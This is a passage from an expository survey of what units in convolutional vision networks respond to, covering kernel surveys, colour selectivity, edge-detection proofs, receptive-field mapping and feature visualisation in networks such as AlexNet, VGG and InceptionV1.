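Gavrikov and Keuper (2022) assembled the largest collection of trained kernels, described in *CNN Filter DB*. They extracted every 3×3 grid of weights from the ordinary convolutional layers of 647 networks, trained on 71 datasets for 11 kinds of task. They call each grid a filter, so a kernel with 64 input channels counts as 64 filters, and the collection contains 1,464,797,156 filters. They scaled each filter by its largest weight, described it as a weighted sum of nine basic patterns, and compared how often the various weightings occur in different networks.

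The distributions differed little between most tasks or most types of image, though medical scans were one exception. But among networks that classify images, the first and last layers differed most from one network to another. Gavrikov and Keuper note that this contradicts the prevailing view that early layers are alike and only late ones vary.

This can be reconciled with Yosinski's observation in several ways. The database contains no kernels larger than 3×3, so it excludes first layers like AlexNet's, which has 11×11 kernels. Gavrikov and Keuper's method would also count two networks as different if both had stripes and colour blobs but in different proportions. And a first layer with 64 units has only 192 kernels, which the method sorts into 70 bins, so some of the measured difference may be noise. In *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, Chowers and Weiss (2022) found the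 first layers of different networks trained on ImageNet highly consistent, so how similar first layers appear seems to depend on the measure.

Depthwise kernels are easier to survey because each is a single grid that can be printed in grey, whatever layer it comes from. Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, collected more than a million kernels for each of two kernel sizes. They trained a small network to compress each kernel to one number and rebuild it from that number, then labelled ranges of the number by looking at the rebuilt kernels. Most kernels fell into a few groups. Some had a positive centre and a negative surround, or the reverse, and some of these were shaped like a cross. Others were positive on one side and negative on the other, which matches an edge, or had a stripe between two stripes of the opposite sign, which matches a line.

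A follow-up paper, *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs* (Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues, 2025), reduces the list to eight patterns. According to the paper, most depthwise kernels have the form ax + b, where x is one of the eight patterns, a scales it and b adds the same constant to every weight. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes the eight as smooth blobs and their edge-like first derivatives.

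Adding a constant to every weight of a kernel can change which patches it responds to most strongly. For example, adding 1 to the weights of the horizontal-edge kernel gives rows of 2, 1 and 0. The differences between the rows stay the same, but a patch with a bright top row now gives 6, while a plain white patch gives 9. A survey that ignores the constant would still class this kernel as an edge filter.

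The names are also harder to apply in deeper layers. A tenth-layer kernel that is positive on the left and negative on the right responds to left-to-right changes in the activation of some ninth-layer unit, rather than to edges in the photograph. What such a change means depends on that unit.

Neither of these surveys covers the first layer of vision transformers, a newer kind of network that begins by cutting the image into square patches. This layer is a convolution whose kernel moves by its own width at each step, so its kernels could be printed like AlexNet's. ConvNeXt and its relatives copy the design. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues leave out these patching layers, saying they are known to learn Gabor-like filters, but cite only the work on AlexNet for this. AlexNet's kernels are 11 pixels wide and move by four, so neighbouring patches overlap. When patches do not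 overlap, an edge may fall anywhere within one or straddle two, and the kernel is not applied at the positions in between, where it might match the edge better. AlexNet is therefore weak evidence that patching layers learn Gabor-like kernels, though they may well do so.

### How many filters fit the description

The share of kernels that fit the standard patterns varies between networks. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee and colleagues classified 98% of the 7×7 depthwise kernels in the best version of ConvNeXtV2, 81% in HorNet, 79% in MogaNet and 57% in ConvMixer. They used a fairly generous criterion, counting any kernel whose correlation with a rebuilt pattern was at least 0.7. At a correlation of 0.7, the pattern accounts for only about half of the variation in the weights. The classified kernels include the centre-surround types, which are not edge detectors, and the survey leaves out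 the first layer.

The two halves of AlexNet's first layer suggest roughly equal numbers of striped and coloured kernels, but the balance varies between networks. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) trained an AlexNet without labels and found that most of its first-layer filters captured only colour. When the images first went through a standard edge filter, the kernels acted like edge detectors. *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021), by Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues, used greyscale images, which leave no colour to learn, and put a layer with a single 11×11 kernel before the usual first layer. That kernel became a centre-surround filter that had a 94% correlation with the textbook formula, and Gabor functions approximated the kernels in the next layer.

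The term "Gabor-like" is also loose. If the wavelength in the Gabor formula is much longer than the kernel, the stripes disappear, leaving a plain blob. A colour blob is therefore a Gabor function too, with different signs in the red, green and blue grids.

Another approach is to measure how much accuracy a network loses when every first-layer kernel has to be a Gabor function. Alekseev and Bobe trained AlexNet on ImageNet with and without this constraint. The constrained network labelled 56.0% of the test images correctly, compared with 56.7% for the ordinary one. Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019), in *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, replaced up to three early layers in several architectures with Gabor layers and also kept good accuracy, though on much smaller images. A network trained without irregular kernels can apparently make up for most of what they contribute, but an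 already trained network may still use them.

Most kernels that fit no pattern are unremarkable. Babaiee and colleagues describe the weights of ConvMixer, the network with the most unclassified kernels, as somewhat noisy. Gavrikov and Keuper distinguish grids whose weights are all close to zero, grids that nearly duplicate others in the same layer, and grids that look random, as if training had hardly changed them. On average, 12% of the grids in a layer were close to zero, and in about a tenth of the layers more than half were. Scaling each kernel by its own largest weight before printing can hide this, because a kernel with almost no effect then looks as vivid as any other.

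### What a picture of the weights leaves out

A printed kernel shows the patch that excites the unit most among all patches with the same total contrast. If each number in a patch is written as mid-grey plus a deviation d, the weighted sum is a constant plus Σ w·d. For a fixed total contrast, Σ d², this sum is largest when the deviations are proportional to the weights, as they are in the printed kernel. If the only limit is that brightness must stay between 0 and 1, the best patch has a 1 wherever the weight is positive and a 0 wherever it is negative.

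The picture is much less helpful for all the other patches. An AlexNet kernel reduces 363 numbers to one, so a vast range of patches that look nothing alike produce the same sum. The horizontal-edge kernel again shows what can happen:

| Faint horizontal edge | With a strong vertical edge added |
|---|---|
| 0.6  0.6  0.6 | 1.0  0.6  0.2 |
| 0.5  0.5  0.5 | 0.9  0.5  0.1 |
| 0.4  0.4  0.4 | 0.8  0.4  0.0 |

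In both patches the top row adds up to 1.8 and the bottom row to 1.2, so the unit gives 0.6 either way. A person would say that the patch on the right shows a vertical edge, since its brightness changes four times as much from left to right as from top to bottom. The picture of the kernel doesn't show how often photographs contain patches like this, so it also doesn't show how often a person would see a horizontal edge where the unit activates.

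The picture of a kernel also omits the bias, which sets the unit's threshold. AlexNet also scales down a unit's activation when certain other units are strongly active at the same position, so the value that reaches the second layer depends on several kernels.

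## Responses to constructed edges, bars and colours

The picture of a kernel shows only the patch that activates it most strongly. To find out how a unit responds to other patches, researchers construct a series of images that differ in one property, such as the orientation of a bar, the width of the stripes in a grating or the hue of a disc, and record the unit's activation for each. A plot of the activation against that property is called a tuning curve. The method comes from physiology, where Hubel and Wiesel did much the same when they rotated a slit of light in front of a cat. It is easier with a network, because a unit always gives the same activation for the same image and researchers can record every unit in a layer at once. The method also works in deeper layers, where pictures of kernels are of little help.

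### A tuning curve for the horizontal-edge kernel

Take the 3×3 kernel with rows of 1, 0 and −1, and a grey patch whose brightness changes steadily by 0.2 per pixel in one direction. If it gets darker from top to bottom, the rows are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the weighted sum is 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2. Turning the direction of the change by an angle θ multiplies the sum by cos θ, which gives this tuning curve:

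| Angle θ | 0° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation after ReLU | 1.2 | 1.04 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

The unit is selective for orientation, but not sharply, since it still gives half its maximum response at 60°. Larger kernels with several stripes have narrower tuning curves. Halving the contrast halves every value in the table but leaves the peak at 0°, so the unit's preferred orientation is more stable than any single activation.

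All the patches in this series are grey, so the curve does not show the response to an edge between two different colours. For a first-layer unit, simple algebra can be used to calculate part of this response.

### Why one unit cannot detect edges of every colour

Let s(x) = b + Σ w·x be the weighted sum of a first-layer unit for a patch x, and suppose that the unit reports an edge whenever s(x) exceeds a threshold t. Take a patch e with red on the left and green on the right, and its twin e′ with green on the left and red on the right. The average of the two patches, pixel by pixel, is a blank patch m in a dull yellow, halfway between red and green. Because s only multiplies and adds,

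s(m) = ½ s(e) + ½ s(e′)

A blank patch is the average of an edge e and its contrast reversal e′, so its weighted sum is the average of s(e) and s(e′). If both sums are above the threshold t, the sum for the blank patch is too. Likewise, a unit whose sum is above t for two colours is also above t for their average. ReLU doesn't help, because it never reverses the order of two sums. For example, the horizontal-edge kernel gives 3 for bright above dark, −3 for dark above bright and 0 for uniform grey, so a threshold low enough to accept both edges would also accept uniform grey.

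Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove and test a closely related result, that a single unit cannot separate colour edges from noise. Their edges are 5×5 colour patches divided along a diagonal, with halves that differ by at least 0.4 in at least two of the three colours. They compare these with patches of random pixel noise rather than blank patches. They reduce each patch to three numbers, the differences between the two halves in average red, green and blue. For noise these differences have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so more than 99.7% of noise patches fall inside a box that extends 0.4 either side of zero. The edges lie outside the box in every direction. A single unit can only divide this space with a flat plane, which cannot separate the box from the edges around it.

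The researchers then trained small networks to tell the edges from the noise. Each update used 16 edge examples and 16 noise examples, and they repeated every experiment 25 times. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Network | After 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | 0.509 | 0.502 |
| One hidden unit and an output | 0.829 | 0.920 |
| Two hidden units and an output | 0.884 | 0.985 |
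| Three hidden units and an output | 0.986 | 0.999 |

The single unit stays at chance, although a single unit could do better. A unit that only checked whether the right half had at least 0.4 more red than the left would accept about a third of the edges and almost no noise, so it would be right about two thirds of the time. No single unit can exceed 75% if every edge is as common as its photographic negative. An edge and its negative average to mid-grey, so a unit that rejects mid-grey misses at least one of the two. Noise patches also come in such pairs, so a unit that accepts mid-grey accepts at least half of the noise. Training probably failed to find the two-thirds solution because each edge and its negative pull the weights in opposite directions.

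A network with one hidden unit can score 0.920 because the unit is a 3×3 kernel that the network applies at several positions of the patch, giving the output several numbers. The T–C network used one kernel in the same way. A network could also do well on this task without recognising edges, because a kernel that responds to speckle would be active at many positions in noise and at few in a patch with two plain halves.

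### Edges against noise in a trained network

Le and Kayal next tested units in VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers of 3×3 kernels that others had trained on photographs. For each of eight orientations, they generated 10,000 edges in random colours and 10,000 noise patches. They gave each unit the threshold that worked best on these same patches and reported the best unit in each layer.

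| Layer | Accuracy of the best unit, across orientations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.60–0.63 |
| 3 | 0.87–0.98 |
| 4 | 0.82–0.97 |
| 5 | 0.81–0.93 |

It is unclear which network these numbers describe. Le and Kayal give the training set as ImageNet in their text, but as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, in the caption of their table. The caption is probably wrong, because they also report the network's accuracy on ImageNet.

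The low scores in the first two layers are convincing because the procedure favours the units. The second layer's scores are more surprising, since three hidden units were enough in the small network and a second-layer unit in VGG-16 can combine the outputs of 64 first-layer units. Training on photographs evidently did not produce a combination that works for edges of all colours.

The high scores from the third layer on belong to the best unit for each orientation, and only 18.0% of all the units tested reached 75%. A high score also does not imply that a unit prefers one orientation, because edges were only ever compared with noise, not with edges at other angles. Le and Kayal plotted tuning curves for some third-layer units and found that a few had a clear peak, much like the cells in cats and monkeys, but many had no particular preference. A unit without a preference could separate edges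 from noise at every angle by responding to anything smooth. Photographs contain far more blank sky than random speckle, so a test against blank patches would be closer to what the units normally have to distinguish.

Le and Kayal object to textbooks treating it as obvious that first-layer units encode edges. One can reply that most people who describe these units this way mean only that each unit signals edges of one polarity and in certain colours. Hubel and Wiesel's edge cells also had a preferred polarity. Le and Kayal's own pictures of a first layer trained on CIFAR-10 fit this weaker description. One kernel matches a diagonal edge between deep orange and light blue, another matches an edge at the same angle between light orange and deep blue, and two more match the opposite diagonal, with the colours in opposite order. Their proof shows that no single first-layer unit can detect edges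 in general, but it does not rule out units that are selective for particular edges.

The proof also does not rule out detection by several units together. Fu's master's thesis at the University of Washington, *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), describes an example in AlexNet. Two first-layer units with Gabor-like kernels prefer opposite polarities, so one responds to the left side of a bright square and the other to its right side. For a dark square on a bright background, they swap sides. A second-layer unit receives input from both, and its map is almost the same for either square. Fu computed the map from only these two of the unit's inputs. The example therefore shows that AlexNet contains the parts of a circuit that ignores polarity, but the unit may behave differently with all its inputs.

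### A first layer made of edge detectors

Le and Kayal also designed a unit that meets the definition of an edge detector more closely. Its activation is

o = b + Σ α |w · (p − p̄)|

where the sum runs over red, green and blue, p is the patch in one colour, p̄ is its average brightness, and α is a positive weight for that colour. Subtracting the average removes any response to blank patches. The grid of weights w is the same for all three colours, and the absolute value makes polarity irrelevant. An absolute value is the sum of two rectified units with opposite signs, so one such unit does the work of six ordinary ones. On the task with diagonal edges and noise it reached 0.999.

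They then trained networks with these units as the first layer and tested them on ordinary photographs, photographic negatives and photographs with shifted colours. One pair of networks used a small version of VGG and was trained on CIFAR-10. The other used ResNet, an architecture with connections that skip layers, and was trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

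| First layer | Ordinary images | Negatives | Shifted colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary units | 82.8% | 32.7% | 61.4% |
| VGG, edge-detecting units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| ResNet, ordinary units | 52.4% | 11.6% | 31.0% |
| ResNet, edge-detecting units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 33.6% |

Negatives hurt the ordinary networks so much that these networks clearly depend on the actual colours and polarities in an image. The networks with true edge detectors do slightly worse on normal photographs, which suggests that the colour information in ordinary first-layer units is useful and not merely a flaw in their edge detection. Their resistance to negatives follows almost directly from the absolute value in the formula, not from finding more edges. In the test against noise, the edge-detecting layer of the VGG network scored 0.869, and the second layer of the ordinary one scored 0.848. The layers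 differed mainly in how much their activation varied with the colours of the edge, with a standard deviation of 2.6 times the mean in the ordinary network and 1.4 times in the other.

After retraining on photographs with shifted colours, the ordinary VGG network's score against noise rose to 0.940, but its activations varied with colour almost as much as before. Le and Kayal conclude that the later layers had learned to handle this variation.

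### Counting the units that respond to colour

The number of units found to respond to colour depends heavily on the measure used. In *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017) showed VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, thousands of photographs in colour and again in grey. They subtracted each unit's average activation for the grey versions from its average for the coloured ones, and called the unit colour-sensitive if the difference was more than two standard deviations, calculated separately for each layer. By this criterion, about 7.1% of the units in every layer are colour-sensitive, with little variation.

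That constancy results mostly from the criterion. In any normal distribution centred on zero, 4.6% of the values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however large or small the values are. A layer in which every unit was highly sensitive to colour could therefore have the same share as a layer in which none was. Engilberge and colleagues also averaged the differences without a threshold, and this average falls with depth.

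Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, started from the photographs instead of altering them. For each unit in VGG-M, a network with five convolutional layers, they collected up to 100 image patches that excited the unit most and averaged them, giving more weight to patches with higher activations. They then found the direction in which the colours of this average patch vary most, v, and compared it with the axis from black to white, b:

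colour selectivity = (angle between v and b) / 90°

The index is 0 for an average patch that varies only between dark and light, and 1 for one that varies only in colour, with constant brightness. By this measure, 40% of the units in the first layer are colour-selective, 30% in the second and about 20% in the deeper layers. Colour also affects the accuracy of the whole network, whose top prediction was wrong for 27.5% of test images in colour and 51.1% of the same images in grey.

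This index depends on the photographs as well as the unit. If most of the patches that match a unit's preferred shape happen to be orange, the index will be high even if the unit would respond just as well to a grey version. Flachot (2022), in *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, makes this criticism, and Rafegas and colleagues themselves note that the preferred colours match the colour biases of ImageNet. Rafegas and Vanrell (2017), in *Color Representation in CNNs*, partly addressed it by adding synthetic versions of the photographs.

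First-layer units can be studied through their kernels, without showing the network any images. Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2018) did this for AlexNet in *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network*, and Flachot's thesis describes the method. They used 35 copies of the network, 34 of which they had trained themselves, and expressed each of the 96 first-layer kernels as a direction in a colour space with one axis for brightness and two for colour. A kernel at 0° from the colour plane responds only to colour, and one at 90° only to brightness. The kernels formed two clusters of about equal size. Most kernels in the colour cluster lay near one of two axes, but this pattern was visible only in the pooled data from all 35 networks.

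The same study measures how coloured and colourless kernels are divided between AlexNet's two processors, a division that Krizhevsky and colleagues had described only in words. In 32 of the 35 networks, the two kinds of kernel were more separated than chance would explain. Networks with a sharper division were slightly more accurate, but accuracy varied by less than 0.5% in total, so the division can't matter much for performance.

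| Study | Network | What counts as responding to colour | Share of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engilberge and colleagues | VGG-19 | Unusually large difference between colour and grey versions, compared with the rest of the layer | About 7% in every layer |
| Rafegas and colleagues | VGG-M | Colour variation in the average of the best patches | 40%, 30%, then about 20% |
| Flachot and Gegenfurtner | AlexNet, first layer only | Weights closer to the colour plane than to the brightness axis | About half |

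The studies agree that colour is more prominent in early layers than in the middle of the network, but they disagree somewhat about the last layers. To test deeper units, Flachot and Gegenfurtner showed AlexNet coloured discs on a grey background. They report in their abstract that units in higher layers respond less to colour on average. In the thesis, Flachot emphasises that the last convolutional layer responds more strongly to coloured stimuli than to grey ones, and that this difference is much larger than in the layers before it. Both can be true, since the late layers responded weakly to the discs overall.

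### Uniform hues and coloured edges

Engilberge and colleagues also measured tuning curves for hue. They made 100 images, each filled with a single fully saturated colour, and recorded the activations of the colour-sensitive units. Most of the curves had one or two peaks. One unit in the last block of convolutional layers responded to yellow, and the photographs that activated it most strongly all showed yellow buses. Another unit responded to nearly every hue except one. Some units did not respond to any of the 100 images, which Engilberge and colleagues attribute to the images' lack of shapes and texture.

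The kernel for an edge with red above green shows how this can happen. It gives 0 for every uniform image, so its hue tuning curve would be flat even though it responds only to colour. Flachot raises this objection to the study, noting that units that respond to edges between colours would hardly respond to uniform images.

Physiologists call a cell of this kind double-opponent because it has opposite colour preferences in different parts of its receptive field. A single-opponent cell has the same preference throughout, like a kernel that subtracts green from red at every position. To tell the two apart in the deep layers of AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (*Color for object recognition*, 2021) took the image patch that excited each unit most and recoloured one segment at a time, leaving the pattern of light and dark unchanged.

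In the first layer of the VGG networks, most colour units were single-opponent. Double-opponent units were common in the first layer of AlexNet and the fourth layer of the VGG networks. Although these two layers are at different depths, the receptive fields in both are roughly ten pixels across. Flachot takes receptive field size to be the deciding factor, which seems plausible because a field three pixels across has little room for two colours side by side. The width of a network's early layers also affects how many units of each type develop. Deeper units could prefer up to three hues, each in a different segment.

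These results suggest that networks code colour and orientation in separate units only in part. About half of AlexNet's first-layer kernels are nearly colourless, and the striped ones among them signal orientation with little regard for colour. Many of the coloured kernels are double-opponent, so they respond to an arrangement of colours and not just to a hue. The units with orange-and-blue diagonals in Le and Kayal's first layer clearly code both colour and orientation. The two are harder to separate in deeper layers. Rafegas and Vanrell describe colour and shape as strongly entangled there, and Flachot cites a study by Taylor and Xu in which the coding of colour depended on the object's shape in the higher layers, though the two seemed separate at first.

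Few of these experiments varied orientation and colour together for the same unit. Le and Kayal did so in VGG-16 by giving the edges at each angle random colours. In 14.9% of the units that distinguished edges from noise better than chance, the standard deviation of the activation was larger than its mean. A change of colour could easily affect the activation of these units more than the presence of the edge did.

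### Mapping receptive fields with bars

Before physiologists measure a cell's tuning curve, they have to find its receptive field, often by moving a bar around until the cell fires. Fu's thesis examines whether this step works in networks, where one can check the answer. A network's architecture determines the largest image region that can affect a unit, but the unit may depend mainly on a small part of that region, and Fu wanted to locate that part.

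Fu presented AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet18 with 33,984 black or white bars in eight orientations, four lengths and three widths, spread over the largest possible region. To map a unit, Fu summed the bars that produced at least half of its maximum response to any bar, giving more weight to those that produced stronger responses. For comparison, Fu made a reference map by taking the 100 photograph patches that excited the unit most and tracing the activation back through the network to the pixels responsible. This map agreed almost perfectly with one made by covering parts of the patches and recording how the activation changed.

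In AlexNet's second layer the two methods mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.81 between the horizontal centres of the excitatory regions. This correlation and the overlap between the maps both dropped quickly in the deeper layers. VGG-16 showed a similar decline, while ResNet18 varied from layer to layer without a clear trend. Fu left out the earliest layers, including the first-layer units that people most often call edge detectors, because bars that fit into such small receptive fields are only a few pixels long.

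Gratings worked even worse than bars. Fu presented 113,280 circular patches of stripes, and the maps consisted largely of overlapping circles, because the whole patch was added to a unit's map even if the unit responded to only one part of it.

One reason for the decline is that bars excite the deeper units only weakly. No unit in AlexNet responded as strongly to its best bar as to its best photograph, and for most units the best bar gave less than half the average response to the ten best photograph patches. Fu suggests that many units need a combination of texture, colour and shape. Contrast may also explain part of the gap. The bars had pixel values of 1 and −1, while Fu had scaled the photographs to a standard deviation of 1, so they must have contained values well outside that range. Since a first-layer unit's weighted sum grows in proportion to contrast, higher-contrast bars might have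 narrowed the gap considerably.

The choice of stimuli can also produce a wrong map. One third-layer unit in AlexNet responds to a magenta spot near the middle of its field, but the map from black and white bars put its receptive field off to the right. When Fu repeated the experiment with bars in eight colours, the magenta bars put it in the correct place. A researcher using only black and white bars would have had no reason to suspect the first map, because the unit responded to some of them more than to others. Even with coloured bars, the maps got worse with depth in AlexNet and VGG-16. A unit's sensitivity to colour also did not predict how well black and white bars would map it.

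## Images that excite a unit most

A tuning curve covers only the stimuli that researchers chose to test, which is why the magenta unit was misplaced when tested with Fu's black and white bars. Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by searching a collection of photographs for those that activate a unit most strongly, or by adjusting the pixels of an artificial image until the activation stops rising. Both methods work in any layer. It is less certain how much these images reveal about a unit's ordinary behaviour, and several groups have tested this.

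### Searching photographs and projecting back to pixels

A researcher searches photographs by running a large collection through the network, recording a unit's activation at every position in every image, and cropping out the patches with the highest activations. For the horizontal-edge kernel, with rows of 1, 0 and −1, the top patches would produce activations close to the maximum of 3. They might show snow on a dark roof or a white windowsill above a shadow.

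A patch also contains things that have nothing to do with the activation. The middle row of the kernel's patch, for instance, can have any brightness at all. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, therefore developed a way to project a single activation back to the pixels:

1. Run the photograph through the network and record, at every pooling step, which position in each block held the largest number.
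2. Choose one activation and set all the others in its layer to zero.
3. Work backwards. At a pooling step, put each number back at its recorded position and fill the rest of the block with zeros. Then turn any negative numbers into zero, as ReLU does.
4. Replace each remaining number with a copy of its unit's kernel, multiplied by that number, and add the copies where they overlap. Repeat the last two steps until the result is an image.

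For the 6×6 image with three bright rows above three dark ones, the horizontal-edge unit has an activation of 3 in the top left block after pooling. The recorded position shows that this activation came from a patch in rows 2 to 4. The projection is three times the kernel, placed at that patch, so row 2 is bright, row 3 neutral and row 4 dark.

The projection of a first-layer unit therefore always looks like its kernel, whatever the photograph contains. A faint horizontal edge crossed by a strong vertical edge would produce the same projection as the faint edge alone. In deeper layers, the photograph affects the projection only through the size of the chosen activation and the positions recorded during pooling. A clean pattern in the projection is therefore not good evidence that the photograph contained an equally clean feature.

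Zeiler and Fergus applied the method to a close relative of AlexNet. For randomly selected units in layers 2 to 5, they showed projections of each unit's nine strongest activations next to the original image patches. They describe the second layer as responding to corners and other combinations of edges and colours, the third to textures such as mesh, and later layers to dog faces and whole objects. The projections for one fifth-layer unit highlight the grass in the background of patches that otherwise seem to have little in common.

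Zeiler and Fergus say less about what the first layer detects than about its faults. AlexNet's first-layer kernels contained very fine and very broad patterns with little in between, and the second-layer pictures had artefacts, which they attributed to the kernels moving four pixels at a time. They reduced the kernels from 11 pixels to 7 and the step from four to two. The new network's top five guesses omitted the correct label for 16.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 18.1% for their copy of AlexNet. The pictures evidently helped them build a better network, but they did not need to know whether first-layer units detect edges to do so.

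As a check, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across some photographs. The activation of a fifth-layer unit fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in its projection. They take this to validate their other pictures too, but their examples cover only the strongest fifth-layer unit for each of three photographs, which is weak evidence for their claims about corners in the second layer. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) makes the more general criticism that people, usually the method's inventors, interpret such pictures subjectively.

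### Building an image by gradient ascent

The other method needs no photographs. Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and Olah and colleagues published a popular version in 2017. It starts with an image of random noise, calculates how the activation a would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, and shifts every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

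Here x is the pixel values, η is the step size, and ∂a/∂x is the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the activation a. The image that results after many repetitions is called a feature visualisation.

The gradient of a first-layer unit's weighted sum is the unit's kernel. If the image starts as uniform mid-grey and η = 0.1, the first step changes the top row to 0.6 and the bottom row to 0.4, which raises the sum for the horizontal-edge kernel from 0 to 0.6. After five steps the top row is white, the bottom row is black and the sum has reached its maximum of 3. The middle row never changes. The calculation has to use the sum before ReLU, at least at the start, because the gradient is zero wherever ReLU gives a constant zero, and the image would not change.

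Researchers often maximise the unit's average activation over the whole map instead of its activation at one position. For the horizontal-edge unit, the best large image is then a set of horizontal stripes, alternating two bright rows with two dark ones, which gives an activation of 3 at about half of all positions. A single edge excites the unit just as strongly at any one position, so the striped image could mislead a viewer into thinking that the unit prefers gratings.

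In deeper layers, plain gradient ascent tends to produce noisy images that mean little to a person. Researchers therefore shift and rotate the image at random between steps, or penalise images that look unnatural. They can also optimise several images at once and reward differences between them, to look for other patterns that excite the unit. The results are easier to read, but they depend partly on someone's idea of a readable image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) remark in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* that these pictures can be as much art and engineering as science.

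### Sorting 1,056 units by hand

In 2020, researchers used both kinds of image to sort the 1,056 units in the first five layers of InceptionV1 into families. They also examined each unit's connections to the layers before and after it. The early units of few other networks have been described in such detail.

The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of Gabor filters and colour-contrast units, as in every other vision network the team had examined, but its kernels are less clean than usual. The team suspects that the error signal hardly reached the early layers during training, because the network predates several techniques that make deep networks easier to train, though they cannot confirm this.

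The Gabor filters almost always come in pairs in which one kernel is the negative of the other. Some second-layer units receive positive weights from both members of a pair, and from other Gabor filters of similar orientation. The effect of these weights is easiest to see with an image whose rows repeat the brightnesses 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The table gives the activations of four kernels when centred on each of these rows: the horizontal-edge kernel, the line kernel with rows of −½, 1 and −½, and their negatives.

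| Unit | Row at 1 | Row at 0.5, below a bright row | Row at 0 | Row at 0.5, below a dark row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge kernel | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative of the edge kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Line kernel | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Negative of the line kernel | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Second-layer unit with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As in Fu's AlexNet example, adding the outputs of the edge kernel and its negative covers both polarities. The sum still has gaps in the middle of each stripe, which the two line kernels fill. The second-layer unit outputs 3 wherever the stripes fall and 0 for uniform grey. InceptionV1's second layer has 1×1 kernels, so its units can combine different first-layer units but not different positions, except through the pooling in between. The team compares such units to the complex cells of the visual cortex, which respond to edges of one orientation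 largely regardless of their exact position.

The first line detectors appear in the third layer, where they make up about 25% of the units. They respond more strongly to one long line than to a striped Gabor pattern. The layer also has units for tiny curves and corners, and a single unit for a very small circle. All these shape units are clearly selective, but they are not detectors in the strict sense because they also respond moderately to incomplete versions of their feature. For example, a line unit may be active when a small curve touches the place where the line should be.

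The fourth layer contains units that respond to black-and-white areas. Almost all of their large weights are negative weights from colour units, so they are active unless some colour turns them off. The compactness detector in the T–C network of 1985 worked in much the same way. The fourth layer also contains units whose preferred image is a triangle. Later layers often seem to use these units simply to detect several edges at once, or combine them with many others to detect convex outlines. The name "triangle detector" therefore describes their preferred image but probably not their role.

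Boundary detectors appear in the fifth layer. The images that excite them most make them look like edge or curve units, and someone who had only those images would probably misclassify them. Only their connections show that they combine several signs of a border between objects, including edges, changes of colour and changes of texture. They mostly ignore the direction of the change.

The team calls its families ad hoc, suspecting that some reflect real groups and treating others as categories of convenience. Some units later got whole articles, while others got only a few minutes of attention. A share such as 25% therefore depends on quick judgements about many of the units, and another team might well get a different number. The team also compares a feature visualisation to a variable name in a computer program, because it is a convenient label that doesn't capture everything the unit does.

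### Fifteen units that nobody was looking for

Researchers who know about Hubel and Wiesel's cells may find edge and line units because they expect them. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes an unexpected family of fifteen units in the fourth layer of InceptionV1. These units respond to a fine, busy pattern on one side of the receptive field and a coarse or smooth one on the other. The photographs that excite them most strongly often show a sharp object, such as the latticework of a microphone, against a blurred background. But the units also respond where there is no object boundary, for example at the text of a watermark.

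This description rests on more than the images that excite the units most. The researchers constructed images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, rotated them, and varied the difference between the two patterns. Each unit responded most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen units covered the full circle. The weights are also consistent with the description. One group of earlier units responds to fine patterns in general and another to coarse ones, and each of the fifteen is excited by one group on one side and by the other group on the opposite side.

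The weights also seem to explain why the visualisations show only greens and magentas on the fine side. Some of the earlier units for fine patterns are slightly sensitive to these colours. Someone with only the visualisation might easily have described the unit as a colour detector.

Similar units exist in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always about 30% of the way through the network. Their discovery is good evidence that researchers can recognise units they don't already know from physiology. It is weaker evidence that researchers can recognise units they can't put into words, because "fine on one side, coarse on the other" is still a short description. The team found no such description for many units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1.

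Researchers have since found neurons with a similar preference in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording from thousands of neurons, then trained convolutional networks to predict the responses. They used these models to synthesise 20 images for each neuron, making the images as different from one another as possible while requiring each to produce at least 85% of the model's response to the neuron's best image. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the responses averaged 75% of the response to the best image, not far below the prediction.

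For many neurons, one part of the 20 images stayed the same while another part showed different pieces of a single texture. In 77% of a random sample of 1,200 neurons, the varying part had finer patterns than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with the high-low frequency units and suggest that both these neurons and those units help to find the boundaries of objects. They tested the preference for boundaries between fine and coarse stripes only in the models, not in living mice. They found that 39% of the neurons preferred boundaries where only the width of the stripes changed, 22% preferred a change of orientation alone, and 38% preferred a change in both.

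### How well people can predict activations

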